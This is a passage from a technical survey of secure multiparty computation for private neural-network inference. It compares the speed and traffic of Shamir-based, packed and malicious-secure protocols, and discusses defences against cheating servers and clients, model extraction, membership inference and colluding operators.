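The repair also nearly eliminates the protocol's speed advantage over Falcon, an earlier three-server system, on the slow network. Before the repair, Liu and colleagues' protocol took 1.2 seconds online with three servers, and Falcon took 2.2. With the safe comparison and the 31-bit prime, the four-layer neural network needs 53 rounds instead of 25, which take 2.1 seconds from network latency alone. In *Helix*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues propose a safe comparison that fits three layers of multiplications into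 one round, which should recover part of the advantage.

The rerun also separates the effect of the threshold from that of the number of servers. With 63 servers throughout, Zhang and colleagues set the number of permitted colluders to 3 and then to 20:

- Total traffic per server, including preprocessing, went from 117 to 118 megabytes.
- Total time on the slow network went from 127 to 133 seconds.
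- Total time on the local network went from 2.6 to 5.8 seconds, probably because the coordinator needs 41 shares instead of 7 to open a product.

An owner who already pays for 63 distant servers therefore saves very little by choosing a low threshold.

### Packed sharing

Zhang and colleagues report that packing k secrets into each polynomial reduces total traffic by a factor of up to 6.8 and total time by a factor of up to 1.8, compared with the repaired protocol. The two figures come from different settings. The table compares both protocols running AlexNet, an eight-layer image network, on small colour photographs over the slow network. Traffic is per server, and both columns include preprocessing.

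| Servers | Colluders tolerated | Secrets per polynomial | Traffic, unpacked → packed (MB) | Time, unpacked → packed (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4 | 2 | 260 → 187 | 57 → 77 |
| 21 | 7 | 4 | 271 → 109 | 99 → 95 |
| 31 | 12 | 4 | 270 → 108 | 140 → 130 |
| 63 | 20 | 12 | 278 → 51 | 288 → 164 |
| 63 | 3 | 29 | 278 → 41 | 274 → 163 |

Traffic falls the most when the scheme protects against only three colluding servers out of 63. The speed-up is largest when it protects against 20, which cuts traffic by a factor of 5.4.

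Packing reduces time much less than traffic because packed polynomials take more computation and the packed ReLU needs four more rounds. With 11 servers, packing makes the query slower. It also raises the total time from 5.9 to 6.3 seconds on the local network with 63 servers and three colluders.

Each row is a fair comparison only if the number of servers is fixed. An owner who can rent fewer could use 11 servers without packing, which tolerate four colluders and finish in 57 seconds. With packing, 63 servers tolerate three colluders and take 163 seconds. Without packing, 41 servers would be enough to tolerate 20 colluders. Zhang and colleagues did not test that number, but the time would probably fall between the 140 seconds for 31 servers and the 288 seconds for 63, so packing might save little time.

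Packing can also move work from the query into preprocessing. The protocol in *TurboPack Honest Majority MPC with Constant Online Communication* (2023) keeps the total online traffic of a multiplication constant as the number of servers, n, grows. But with preprocessing included, the total is 10n + 44 field elements, compared with 4n for the best earlier protocols. For 63 servers, that is 674 elements instead of 252. This is a reasonable tradeoff for a service that has idle time between queries and clients who want fast answers.

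### Mixing ordinary and packed shares

Li and colleagues use packed sharing only for the non-linear layers and ordinary Shamir sharing for the linear ones. Packing suits a ReLU layer because the layer processes each value independently. In linear layers, extra additions and copies cancel much of the saving from packing. Leaving these layers unpacked loses very little, since a linear output takes two field elements and a safe ReLU takes hundreds.

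The servers have to convert between the two kinds of sharing at every boundary. Li and colleagues build the conversions into the layer protocols, so that they add no communication. Zhang and colleagues list a rule by which the servers can at least do the packing without communication, but it requires ordinary sharings that hide their secrets at different positions instead of all at zero.

Take p = 101 again, and let the line 7 + 3z hide 7 at position 0, while the line 9 + 5z hides 4 at position −1. The three servers hold 10, 13 and 16 for the first secret and 14, 19 and 24 for the second. Server i multiplies its first share by i + 1 and subtracts i times its second share:

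- Server 1 gets 2 × 10 − 14 = 6.
- Server 2 gets 3 × 13 − 2 × 19 = 1.
- Server 3 gets 4 × 16 − 3 × 24 = −8, or 93.

These results lie on the parabola 7 + z − 2z², which packs both secrets because it equals 7 at position 0 and 4 at position −1. The multiplier i + 1 comes from the line z + 1, which is 1 at position 0 and 0 at position −1. The multiplier −i comes from the line −z, which is 0 at position 0 and 1 at position −1.

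Linear layers can place their outputs at the right positions without extra messages. At the end of a degree reduction, each server subtracts its share of the mask from a public number, so if the mask's polynomial hides the mask at position −1, the output is also at position −1.

The conversion raises the degree from 1 to 2. In general, ordinary sharings that tolerate c colluders become packed sharings of degree c + k − 1, and multiplying two of these requires n ≥ 2(c + k) − 1 servers. With 21 servers and k = 4, c is at most 7, the same as in Zhang and colleagues' fully packed protocol. Mixed sharing therefore saves communication in the linear layers but does not restore the collusion tolerance lost to packing.

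Li and colleagues report that their protocol uses 3.6 to 6.1 times less traffic than Liu and colleagues' protocol. It was 1.5 to 4.3 times faster on a slow network, and ranged from about equally fast to 2.3 times faster on a local one. These speed-ups look better than those of full packing, but such ratios depend on the test networks and on k, so they do not establish which protocol is faster for a given number of colluders.

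### Three and five servers with graphics processors

SSNet, Duan and colleagues' system, handles much larger image networks. Each server had its own graphics processor, and all the servers were in one Amazon region, with delays of 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds. The 50-layer network ResNet-50 took 1.96 seconds per photograph and 1.05 gigabytes of total traffic with three servers, and 3.64 seconds and 2.61 gigabytes with five.

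The increase in traffic matches Duan and colleagues' formulas. Their degree reduction makes servers send new shares to each other, so a linear output takes at least 3t² − 3t field elements in total. Truncation and ReLU take at least 3t − 3 each. A value that passes through all three steps needs 12 elements when t = 2 and 30 when t = 3, which is 2.5 times as many. With 21 servers and t = 11, a linear output would need at least 330 elements, compared with 40 during the query for the Damgård–Nielsen method. SSNet is therefore a poor choice for large groups, even apart from its security.

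Distance between servers slows inference more than the additional two servers do. ResNet-101 took 0.021 seconds without protection, 3.19 seconds on three servers in the same region, and 68.5 seconds across sites. Protection thus made the network about 150 times slower within a region and more than 3,000 times slower across sites.

Processing images in a batch saves time only when network delay accounts for most of the running time. AlexNet took 0.26 seconds for a batch of 64 small photographs and 0.11 seconds for one, because the whole batch shares the same rounds of communication. But traffic still grows with every image, and ResNet-50 took 16.9 seconds for a batch of eight photographs, slightly longer than for eight separate queries.

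Much of SSNet's speed comes from using masks that leak information, which lets it finish a ReLU in one round. CryptGPU, an earlier three-server system, uses a bitwise comparison and took 9.3 seconds and 3.1 gigabytes of traffic to run the same ResNet-50. CryptGPU's figures are probably a better guide than SSNet's to the time and traffic private inference requires on this hardware.

### Language models

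The newest semi-honest figures for language models come from *FuseFSS*, which uses two servers and tolerates one corrupted server. For a text of 128 tokens, BERT-base took 1.15 seconds online with 0.89 gigabytes of traffic, GPT-2 took 1.07 seconds with 0.78 gigabytes, and the larger GPT-Neo took 5.1 seconds with 3.9 gigabytes. Because of attention, traffic grows faster than the length of the text. Going from 32 to 512 tokens raised BERT-base's traffic from 0.18 to 6.3 gigabytes and its time from 0.55 to 5.3 seconds.

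The system's weights are public by default, so the protocol protects the client's text but not the owner's model. The times also exclude the dealer's work preparing the keys.

The paper projects that BERT-base would take 3.4 seconds on a local network and 9.9 seconds on a wide-area one. Its wide-area network has a delay of 4 milliseconds and carries 400 megabytes per second, which is a tenth of the delay and 32 times the bandwidth in Liu and colleagues' tests. At the 100 megabits per second in those tests, sending 0.89 gigabytes could take up to 71 seconds.

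The earlier estimate for BERT-base under Shamir's scheme was roughly 7 gigabytes per server with the 31-bit prime. Transferring that much data over the same slow connection would take more than nine minutes, even if the servers shared the coordination work equally.

### Speed beside protection

The table lists each online time with the number of colluders the protocol withstands. "Digits" is the four-layer network. For the two published protocols that leak, the table gives both the number claimed in the paper and the actual number. A zero means that a single server can learn secrets.

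| System | Servers | Colluders tolerated | Task | Network | Online time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, as published | 3 | 1 claimed, 0 actual | Digits | Slow | 1.2 s |
| Liu and colleagues, as published | 63 | 31 claimed, 0 actual | Digits | Slow | 4.6 s |
| The same protocol, repaired, 61-bit prime | 11 | 4 | Digits | Slow | 9.9 s |
| The same protocol, repaired, 61-bit prime | 63 | 20 | Digits | Slow | 45.2 s |
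| Zhang and colleagues, packed | 63 | 20 | Digits | Slow | 26.5 s |
| Zhang and colleagues, packed | 63 | 3 | Digits | Slow | 20.1 s |
| Duan and colleagues | 3 | 1 claimed, 0 actual | ResNet-50 | Local | 2.0 s |
| Duan and colleagues | 5 | 2 claimed, 0 actual | ResNet-50 | Local | 3.6 s |
| CryptGPU | 3 | 1 | ResNet-50 | Local | 9.3 s |
| *FuseFSS*, public weights | 2 | 1 | BERT-base, 128 tokens | Two-server test machine | 1.15 s |

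The fairest comparison is between the repaired and packed protocols with 63 servers and 20 colluders. Zhang and colleagues ran both on the same machines, with the same prime and the same network, and packing made the query 1.7 times faster. The two rows for the repaired protocol are harder to compare. Each of the 11 parties had its own machine, while the 63 parties shared machines, so part of the increase from 9.9 to 45.2 seconds may come from the test setup.

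SSNet and CryptGPU ran the same network on similar hardware but offer different privacy, so the ratio between their times does not measure which is better engineered. No other row in the table is comparable to the language-model row, which differs in the task, the network and what it hides.

None of these tests measured how long a large image network takes on five servers with a comparison that hides the sign, which is what a hospital renting five clouds would most want to know. The nearest case is VGG16 with small photographs on 11 servers, four of which may collude. With the repaired protocol, the online phase took 5.8 seconds on the local network and about three minutes on the slow one.

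## What changes when servers break the protocol

All of these timings are for servers that follow the protocol. A server that breaks it can change the client's answer by sending a single false message.

In the earlier example with p = 101 and t = 2, three servers computed 3·5 − 2·4 = 7. They sent the masked results 45, 42 and 38 to the coordinator, which opened 47. Suppose server 2 sends 5 instead of 42. The coordinator now opens 3 × 45 − 3 × 5 + 38 = 158, which is 57 modulo 101, and after subtracting the mask the servers hold shares of 17. Server 2 has no access to 7 or 17, but it can calculate that it added exactly 10, because changing 42 to 5 adds 64 modulo 101, and interpolation multiplies that by −3 to give −192, which is 10 modulo 101. The coordinator cannot detect the change, because any three points lie on some parabola. If the output is the score for one diagnosis, server 2 can add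 enough to make that diagnosis win almost every time.

### Correctness, privacy and availability

With a false message, the protocol no longer guarantees a correct answer, and it can also leak private data. Suppose server 2 adds 10 to a value just before a ReLU. If the value was 7, the ReLU returns 17 instead of 7, and the client's answer probably changes. If the value was −30, the ReLU returns 0 with or without the change, and the answer is still correct. A client who complains about a strange result or sends the same scan again therefore reveals to server 2 that the hidden value was probably positive. If the client keeps resubmitting, the server can vary the amount it adds and halve the range of possible values each time. A model owner who colludes with server 2 can turn these ranges into constraints on the client's scan.

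A badly placed check leaks information in the same way. If the software aborts only when the final answer looks wrong, whether it aborts depends on the hidden value.

Availability is the easiest of the three to attack. With n = 2t−1, every multiplication needs all the servers, so one server can stop the service by not responding. A semi-honest security proof covers none of these cases because it assumes that every server follows the protocol.

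### Checking many multiplications at once

The servers can check a whole batch of products with one randomly weighted sum. If a cheater adds errors of 2 and −2 to two products, the errors cancel in a plain sum. If the servers first multiply the two products by random numbers ρ₁ and ρ₂, the errors cancel only when ρ₁ = ρ₂, which has probability 1/101 here and about one in two billion with a 31-bit prime. The servers must choose these numbers after the multiplications, because a cheater who knew in advance that they would be 4 and 9 could add errors of 9 and −4, which would cancel in the weighted sum.

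To find what the combination should be, the servers need another multiplication, which a cheater could also corrupt. A standard way round this replaces two products with one that is just as hard to fake. Take the claims 3 × 5 = 15 and −2 × 4 = −8:

1. On their shares, the servers form the line f with f(1) = 3 and f(2) = −2, and the line g with g(1) = 5 and g(2) = 4. This takes no messages.
2. They multiply f(3) = −7 by g(3) = 3 and get −21.
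3. They form the parabola h that passes through 15, −8 and −21 at the positions 1, 2 and 3. If all three products are right, h equals f·g everywhere.
4. They pick a random position, say 10, and keep only the claim f(10) × g(10) = h(10). Here −42 × −4 = 168, and h(10) is also 168.

If a cheater had changed −8 to −6, h(10) would be 42. A wrong parabola agrees with f·g at no more than two positions, so the cheater escapes detection only if the random position is one of them. The servers repeat the halving until one product is left. They then mix in a random product, so that the last numbers reveal nothing, and open those numbers.

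The smallest digit-recognition network has 118,016 multiplications in its linear layers and roughly 20,000 more in its ReLUs, so halving the list of multiplications 18 times is enough. The halvings add about 70 field elements of traffic per server, compared with thousands for the query itself. The bound for each step implies that a cheating server escapes detection with probability at most about one in 60 million, and running the check a second time squares that bound. The extra rounds slow the query more than the extra traffic does, adding at least 0.7 seconds on a network with a 40-millisecond delay. Splitting the list into 16 parts at a time instead of two reduces the 18 steps to five.

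The check also keeps aborts from leaking information about the secrets. Whether the check fails depends on the errors and the random numbers but not on the secrets, and the servers release the answer only after it passes.

The check needs more care in systems that compute modulo a power of two, such as the three-server platform in *Aegis*, by Lu, Zhang and colleagues. Modulo 128, an error of 64 becomes zero whenever its random multiplier is even, which is half the time. The servers therefore have to run the check with larger numbers. Shamir's scheme doesn't have this problem because it uses prime fields.

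### Checking the shares themselves

A dishonest client can replace its input shares with values that do not lie on any polynomial of the right degree. Suppose the three servers hold the shares 13, 23 and 33 of the weight 3, and the client sends them 1, 0 and 0 as its input. Their products are 13, 0 and 0, which interpolate to 39. This is three times server 1's share, which the client should not be able to learn.

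Verifiable secret sharing prevents this. In a simple version, the client also shares one random number. The servers choose a random multiplier for each input. Each server multiplies its input shares by these multipliers, adds its share of the random number, and publishes the sum. The client's input 5 had the shares 25, 45 and 65, and its input 4 had the shares 54, 3 and 53. With the multipliers 2 and 3, and with 38, 46 and 54 as shares of the random number, the servers publish 48, 44 and 40, which lie on a line as they should. If server 3 had received 66 instead of 65, it would publish 42, and the three numbers would not lie on a line.

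With three servers, however, server 3 could also publish 42 to make an honest client appear dishonest. In some schemes, the client publishes commitments that fix its polynomial's coefficients without revealing them, so anyone can settle such a dispute.

A client can share its input correctly and still submit values outside the valid range. A pixel value of a million would make the sums in the network overflow, and the client would get answers from a computation that the owner never intended to sell. Testing 784 pixels with ordinary comparisons would take more work than the 256 ReLUs in the small network. It takes less work if the client shares each pixel as eight bits and the servers check that b² = b for all the bits in one random combination. This increases the client's upload from three kilobytes per server to about 25.

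### Silent servers and lying servers

Error correction goes further than detection because it recovers the right value even when some shares are wrong. Suppose four servers hold shares of 7 on the line 7 − 3z modulo 101. The shares are 4, 1, 99 and 96, but server 2 reports 50. The points from servers 1, 3 and 4 are the only three on a common line, so the client can discard the 50 and recover 7. With only the first three servers, the client would see 4, 50 and 99. Each pair gives a different line, so the client can tell that a share is wrong but not which one.

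For a polynomial of degree d, with m servers silent and e sending wrong shares, the client can recover the secret if the number of servers n satisfies n ≥ d + 1 + m + 2e. A wrong share requires two extra servers and a missing share only one, because the client has to correct the error as well as replace the share. The table applies this condition to the case where all t−1 corrupted servers misbehave, with the number for t = 3 in brackets.

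| What the servers open | Everyone behaves | t−1 stay silent, or lie and get noticed | t−1 lie and get corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored secret or an answer | t (3) | 2t−1 (5) | 3t−2 (7) |
| A product before degree reduction | 2t−1 (5) | 3t−2 (7) | 4t−3 (9) |

Five servers with t = 3 can therefore tolerate the loss of two only after the computation is finished. If none are missing, a client should request all five shares of its answer. Any three would produce an answer even if one of them were false, but with all five the client can detect a false share.

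Correcting an answer requires n ≥ 3t−2 servers, so fewer than a third of them may cheat. A product's polynomial has twice the degree, so correcting a product directly works only if fewer than a quarter cheat. Beaver triples avoid this stricter limit because the values the servers open are shared with polynomials of degree only t−1. Once the servers have prepared and checked the triples, 3t−2 servers are enough.

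### Abort, fairness and guaranteed output

Cryptographers distinguish three levels of protection against malicious participants.

*Security with abort* means that honest participants never accept a wrong answer, though cheaters can prevent them from getting an answer at all. Under cryptographic assumptions, protocols can achieve this even if all but one of the participants cheat. Systems that multiply Shamir shares still need an honest majority.

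*Fairness* means that cheaters cannot obtain the output while denying it to the other participants. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that fairness is impossible in general when half or more of the participants may cheat. Fairness matters less for rented servers, since they never receive the output, but it would matter if a hospital and an insurer were both supposed to receive it.

*Guaranteed output* means the right answer arrives whatever the cheating servers do. This is possible when fewer than half of the servers cheat, if the servers can broadcast messages reliably and accept a tiny chance of error. Ruling out error entirely requires that fewer than a third cheat.

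Protocols designed for speed usually abort when a server misbehaves. If the client goes offline after sending its query, one faulty server can therefore leave it with no result when it returns.

### Four servers with one cheater

*Fantastic Four* (Dalskov, Escudero and Keller, 2021) presents a protocol for exactly four servers, one of which may be malicious. It uses replicated sharing with four pieces. Each server lacks a different piece, so each piece is held by three servers. When a server needs a number that two others can both compute, it can compare their versions, at most one of which is false if only one server cheats. This redundancy replaces most other checks. In the paper's benchmarks, the version with abort performed about as well as an efficient three-server protocol for semi-honest servers, so an owner could protect against one cheater for roughly the price of a fourth server.

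The paper's other contribution concerns guaranteed output. Suppose server 1 complains that servers 2 and 3 sent it contradictory numbers. One of these three must be cheating, so server 4 is honest. In earlier designs, the others then sent server 4 all their shares, and it finished the computation on the unprotected data. This satisfies the formal definition, which protects secrets only from corrupted servers. Dalskov and colleagues object that clients expect privacy from every server, and that an honest company may not want to receive a stranger's medical data because someone else's machine was faulty.

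In the alternative approach, the servers identify two suspects and exclude one of them. The remaining three convert their shares and continue with a protocol that can still detect a cheater. It computes everything twice, once on each secret x and once on r·x for a secret random r. To avoid detection, a server that adds 10 to x would have to add 10r to r·x, but it does not know r. If another error occurs, the remaining suspect must be the cheater, and the other two servers can finish with a semi-honest protocol. No single server sees the data at any point.

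This solution relies on there being only one cheater. An owner who worries about two colluding companies needs a protocol for more servers.

### Helix and larger groups

In *Helix*, Zhang and colleagues extend many-server inference to handle malicious servers, as long as a majority of the servers are honest. They argue that the semi-honest assumption becomes less realistic as the number of servers grows, because every server has to follow the protocol. Standard techniques could add checks to Liu and colleagues' protocol, but they would add significant overhead.

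The privacy problem they found is in the semi-honest protocol's one-round comparison, which reveals where two numbers differ. Added checks would not have helped, since even a server that follows every instruction receives the leaked information. Their replacement computes three layers of multiplications in one round. A 31-bit comparison needs about five layers, so two rounds should be enough for that step, and a ReLU should take about four rounds instead of the seven needed with the multiplication tree. For the four-layer digit network, this would mean 32 rounds instead of 53, or 1.3 seconds of network delay instead of 2.1.

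*Helix* also reduces the work of checking. It compresses the multiplication checks by reusing values from the computation. Openings need checking too, because a dishonest coordinator can announce a false value or tell different servers different things. *Helix* checks openings in batches, so the servers don't have to verify every opened number separately.

With 63 parties, the online phase took 1.9 times as long as in Liu and colleagues' protocol on a local network and 1.1 times as long on a slow one. Preprocessing took 1.2 and 1.1 times as long, respectively. These are the best cases, and the overhead is larger for other networks. If the ratios held for the four-layer neural network, a query would take about 0.18 seconds on the local network and 5.1 seconds on the slow one. The overhead is surprisingly small, given that it includes both repairing the leak in Liu and colleagues' protocol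 and adding the checks. An owner who already accepts the delays of a large, widely spread group of servers has little reason to settle for semi-honest security.

### Language models and dishonest majorities

For language models, the non-linear functions are again the main obstacle. *SMASH* makes the total traffic for these functions grow in proportion to the number of servers instead of its square, so going from three servers to 21 would multiply the traffic by seven instead of 49. It uses lookup tables, which the servers have to rotate by a secret amount. The rotation relies on the discrete Fourier transform, which turns shifting a list into multiplying its transformed entries by simple factors. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why, guard against servers that break the protocol. The framework also converts between shares of numbers and shares of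 bits without heavy cryptography, and its online phase takes a constant number of rounds.

*SMASH* ran up to 18.9 times faster than earlier frameworks that protect against malicious servers, and in the best case it cut communication by a factor of more than a hundred. One of those earlier frameworks, *MD-ML* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024), tolerates a dishonest majority of servers. Speed-ups over such slow baselines are easier to achieve than speed-ups over honest-majority protocols, and they do not show that a chatbot on many servers would respond in a reasonable time. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) also protects against malicious servers, and it runs large transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on three servers.

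Some designs relax the dishonest-majority setting to speed up inference. In *Efficient Private Inference Based on Helper-Assisted Malicious Security Dishonest Majority MPC*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) add a helper to the computing parties. On two neural networks for images, they report running 2.4 to 25.7 times faster than systems without a helper on a local network, and 1.3 to 9.5 times faster on a slow one. The user must then decide whom to trust as the helper, much as with the dealer in SSNet.

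### Clients that cheat

The operator of a service open to the public knows which companies run its servers but not who its clients are. Ryan Lehmkuhl and colleagues made this point in *MUSE* (2021), which concerns two-party protocols between a client and the server that owns the model. According to Fang, Zheng and Gu in *CRISP*, *MUSE* showed that a malicious client could recover all the model's parameters from protocols designed for semi-honest parties, with far fewer queries than the best attacks that use only the model's answers.

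These protocols are vulnerable because the client holds one of the two shares of every inner value and can change its share. Suppose the last layer computes 3x₁ − 2x₂ from the hidden values 5 and 4, so the score is 7. If the client adds 1 to its share of x₁, the score becomes 10, and the difference of 3 is the first weight. For a last layer with 128 inputs and ten scores, one ordinary query and 128 altered ones would reveal all 1,280 weights. To recover the weights of earlier layers, the client can add a large number before each later ReLU, so that the ReLU's input is positive and passes through unchanged. The later layers are then linear, and the client already knows their weights.

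The defence is to authenticate the client's shares. *SIMC 2.0* (2022) describes a version in which the server picks a secret key α and the parties share αx alongside every x. If α = 17 and x = 5, then αx = 85. A client that changes 5 to 6 would also have to change 85 to 102, but it can only guess that number without knowing α.

*MUSE*'s defence took about 15 times the computation and communication of Delphi, the semi-honest protocol it builds on. Fang and colleagues report that SIMC, the successor to MUSE, was at least four times as efficient in computation as MUSE and used less than a twenty-eighth of the communication. They also report that *CRISP* cuts SIMC's communication by up to another 94%. They found that SIMC can leak inner values when combined with certain optimisations that reuse encrypted circuits. In their experiment on one fully connected layer, the leaked values were enough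 to recover the weights almost exactly.

With several servers, the client holds shares of only its query and answer, so it cannot change intermediate values on its own. This removes its main means of attack. It can still send malformed or out-of-range inputs, which the checks on shares are meant to catch.

The full attack works again if the client colludes with one server. That server can send a false message that adds 1 to any inner value, just as server 2 added 10, and the client can see the effect in its answer. Under semi-honest rules, a client and t−1 servers learn only what they can infer about the weights from the answers. If a server may cheat, one server and one client can extract the model, however large t is, unless the servers check their multiplications before they release the answer. Brüggemann, Schick and colleagues extend the *MUSE* and SIMC approach to three parties. Only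 one party may be malicious, and everyone knows in advance which one, just as only the client may be malicious in *MUSE*. Their protocols do not cover a client and a server that cheat together, which is the case that an owner renting several servers has most reason to fear.

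## Leaks and collusion the proof does not cover

Checks on the servers' multiplications stop a client and a server from extracting a model by cheating. A client that follows the protocol can still learn a lot, because the definition of privacy allows it to learn every answer and anything it can work out from those answers.

### What the answers reveal about the weights

A client can recover the weights of a single linear layer directly from the answers. If such a model has 784 inputs, 785 queries reveal all its parameters, with one query for the biases and one for each pixel's weights.

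ReLU networks take more work. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network is a linear function of its input. When the client moves an input past the point where one switches, the slopes of the scores change. If the neuron computes ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂ − 5), the slopes in the x₁ and x₂ directions change in the ratio 3 to −2, which gives the client the neuron's weights up to a common factor. The size of the factor doesn't matter because the next layer can absorb it, but the sign is harder to find because ReLU(−3x₁ + 2x₂ + 5) switches at the same point and changes the slopes by the same amounts.

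*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) traces this method to a 2020 paper by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov. Their attack needed a manageable number of queries but exponential time to find the signs. Attacks on convolutional networks with max or average pooling followed in 2026.

Random rounding makes slopes harder for the client to measure when the network runs on shares. With 12 fractional bits, two scores can each be off by 0.0005, so a slope measured over a step of 0.01 can be off by 0.1. A longer step reduces this error but may cross other neurons' switching points. But the client can average repeated queries, so rounding probably slows the attack without stopping it.

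An owner can also have the servers find the highest score while the scores stay secret-shared, and send the client only the label. For ten scores this takes four stages of comparisons, or about 28 rounds with the repaired comparison, which adds 1.1 seconds at a delay of 40 milliseconds per round. A client trying to copy the network then has to search for inputs at which the label changes. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) shows that labels alone can be enough. Its attack copied networks trained on images of digits and clothing, and the copies gave the same label as the originals more than 98% of the time. These networks had four or six hidden layers of only 16 neurons each, while Liu and colleagues' smallest test network had 128 neurons per hidden layer.

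*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) identifies a reason larger networks may resist extraction. Some neurons are on for almost every input, and finding an input that switches one off can take exponentially many queries. The paper also offers a partial workaround, which uses other layers to build the best copy the available answers allow.

Query limits help most against exact copying of the model. Liu and colleagues' smallest network has about 118,000 weights and constants. If each of the ten scores in an answer determines roughly one of these values, a client needs at least 11,800 queries. A label carries at most 3.3 bits, so at 16 bits per weight, a client that sees only labels needs about 570,000 queries. But a client that wants only a model of similar accuracy can train its own on the answers, usually with far fewer queries. An ordinary provider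 could look for suspicious inputs, whereas these servers see only random-looking shares. They can count a client's queries, but the client can get around a limit by opening several accounts.

### Training data and added noise

Answers can also reveal training data. In a membership inference attack, a client tries to find out whether a particular record, such as one patient's hospital stay, was in the training set. Models tend to produce higher confidence scores for records they were trained on.

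*PRICURE* (Jarin, 2021) combines secret sharing with random noise to counter this. Two servers hold additive shares of models from many owners and run the client's query on each model. A trusted aggregator then reconstructs the answers, combines them, adds noise and sends the result to the client. The noise is chosen to satisfy differential privacy, which requires that adding or removing one training record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, or about 1.105 for ε = 0.1.

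Jarin tested an attack where random guessing would be 50% accurate. With ε = 0.1, the attack's accuracy fell from 57.1% to 51.2% on clothing images and from 61.2% to 52.1% on hospital records. A smaller ε adds more noise, and too much noise makes the system's answers inaccurate. With 50 model owners, the system recognised 92.6% of handwritten digits at ε = 0.05 but only 55.5% at ε = 0.03.

These figures are for a single answer. The guaranteed factor compounds with each query, so after 100 queries at ε = 0.1 it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A client can also repeat one query and average out the noise. An ordinary service could prevent this by returning the same noisy answer each time, but servers that receive fresh random shares cannot easily recognise a repeated query.

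The aggregator sees every answer in the clear, so the client has to trust it completely. A t-out-of-n system can avoid this by having every server contribute part of the noise, as it does for masks. With five servers and t = 3, a client that colludes with two servers can subtract their noise, so the other three must supply enough noise on their own. Jarin credits Bargav Jayaraman and colleagues with adding noise inside a secure computation in 2018, for training rather than inference. *MIOPE* (Maat, Davies and colleagues, 2025) also queries several models without a trusted aggregator. It hides each model's output from the client, which still receives the combined answer.

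### Running the wrong function

*SONNI* describes another way to extract weights, the "Silver Platter" attack, in a setting with a single server where the client and the model provider must decrypt the answer together. A malicious server returns the encrypted weights instead of the encrypted answer. The provider helps decrypt them because it cannot see what they are, and the client reads the weights.

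Under Shamir's scheme, a group of servers smaller than the threshold cannot leak a weight by sending the client shares of it instead of shares of a score. With five servers and t = 3, the client learns nothing from two such shares. A third server would have to send its share too, and three servers can rebuild the model anyway.

The attack does apply if someone can change the program that all the servers run. For example, they could make the last layer copy ten weights into the ten scores. This is a valid function, so honest servers would compute it correctly and every check on their multiplications would pass. The privacy proof would still hold because the weights would now be the permitted output. Each operator should therefore compare its program with a version that the owner and the client have both approved. *SONNI* uses test inputs whose correct answers only the provider knows. In a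 threshold system, such tests would catch a program that always outputs weights, but not one that does so only when a query contains a secret marker.

### Silent collusion and shared weaknesses

*Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) points out that the person who dealt the shares cannot tell when t operators have pooled them, let alone prove it to a judge.

A high threshold makes such a coalition unlikely only if the servers fail independently. Suppose each operator has a 5% chance per year of losing its shares to an intruder who colludes with the other operators' intruders. Suppose there is also a 1% chance per year of an event that exposes every server at once, such as a back door in the software they all run. The table gives the chance that at least t shares are lost within a year.

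| Arrangement | Independent breaches only | With the 1% shared event |
|---|---|---|
| 5 operators, t = 3 | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| 21 operators, t = 11 | 0.0000001% | 1.0% |
| 21 servers, seven in each of three clouds, t = 11 | 0.73% | 1.7% |

In the last row, the 5% applies to each cloud, and any two clouds together hold 14 shares. If breaches are independent, going from five operators to 21 makes a loss about a million times less likely. When the shared event is included, the risk falls only from 1.1% to 1.0%. The percentages are invented, but for any plausible values the shared event accounts for most of the risk once t is moderately large.

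One operator should run fewer than t servers, and the same limit therefore applies to anything else the servers share, such as software or a country. With five servers and t = 3, at most two may run the same implementation of the protocol, so the owner needs three independently written ones. Writing three is expensive, and few research systems have even a second implementation. Placing the servers in different countries is easier, but distance adds delay to every round.

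### Separate operators in practice and in law

The best-known early deployment was a 2008 auction in which Danish farmers traded sugar beet contracts using Shamir shares. Its three servers belonged to independent parties: the sugar company, the growers' association and the research project behind the software. The company and the growers had opposing interests as buyer and sellers, which is a better reason to expect them not to collude than a clause in a contract.

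During the Covid pandemic, Apple and Google's exposure notification system split statistics from phones between servers run by the non-profit Internet Security Research Group and the US National Cancer Institute. Both deployments show that separate organisations will run such servers, but they needed much simpler arithmetic than a neural network does, so they don't show that inference on such servers is practical.

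European law gives operators a further reason to separate. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, published recommendations on sending personal data to countries without equivalent protection. It accepts split processing as an effective safeguard under several conditions:

- No single part of the data can identify a person, even in combination with what the authorities in the receiving country may already know.
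- Each part goes to a separate company in a different jurisdiction.
- Any joint computation is secure against active adversaries, meaning servers that break the protocol.
- There is no evidence that the authorities in those jurisdictions work together in a way that would let them combine the parts.

A semi-honest protocol fails the third condition, no matter how many colluding servers it tolerates. *Helix*, which handles malicious servers, could meet it. Five servers in one cloud region fail the second condition. The recommendations cover only transfers out of the EU, but a hospital could reasonably apply the same conditions to processing within the EU.

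### Refreshing the shares

Resharing protects stored weights against a mobile adversary, which breaks into one server after another. Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung proposed this defence in 1991. Each refresh takes four steps:

1. Each server picks a random polynomial of degree at most t−1 whose value at zero is 0.
2. It sends every other server that polynomial's value at the other server's number.
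3. Each server adds all the values it receives, and its own, to its old share.
4. Each server erases the old share and the values from steps 1 to 3.

In the earlier example with p = 101 and t = 2, the weight 3 has the shares 13, 23 and 33. If the servers pick the lines 4z, 20z and 50z, the sum is 74z, whose values mod 101 are 74, 47 and 20. Adding these to the old shares gives the new shares 87, 70 and 53, which lie on the line 3 + 84z. Servers 1 and 2 can still recover the weight, since 2 × 87 − 70 = 104, which is 3 mod 101. An intruder with server 1's old share and server 2's new one computes 2 × 13 − 70 = −44, which is 57 mod 101, and learns nothing about the weight.

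Refreshing the shares monthly helps greatly against slow intruders. With five operators, t = 3 and the same 5% annual risk, three independent breaches would have to happen within the same month. The annual chance of this falls from about one in 860 without refreshing to one in 110,000. These figures assume that the operators remove each intruder before the next refresh, since an intruder who is still present can copy the new share.

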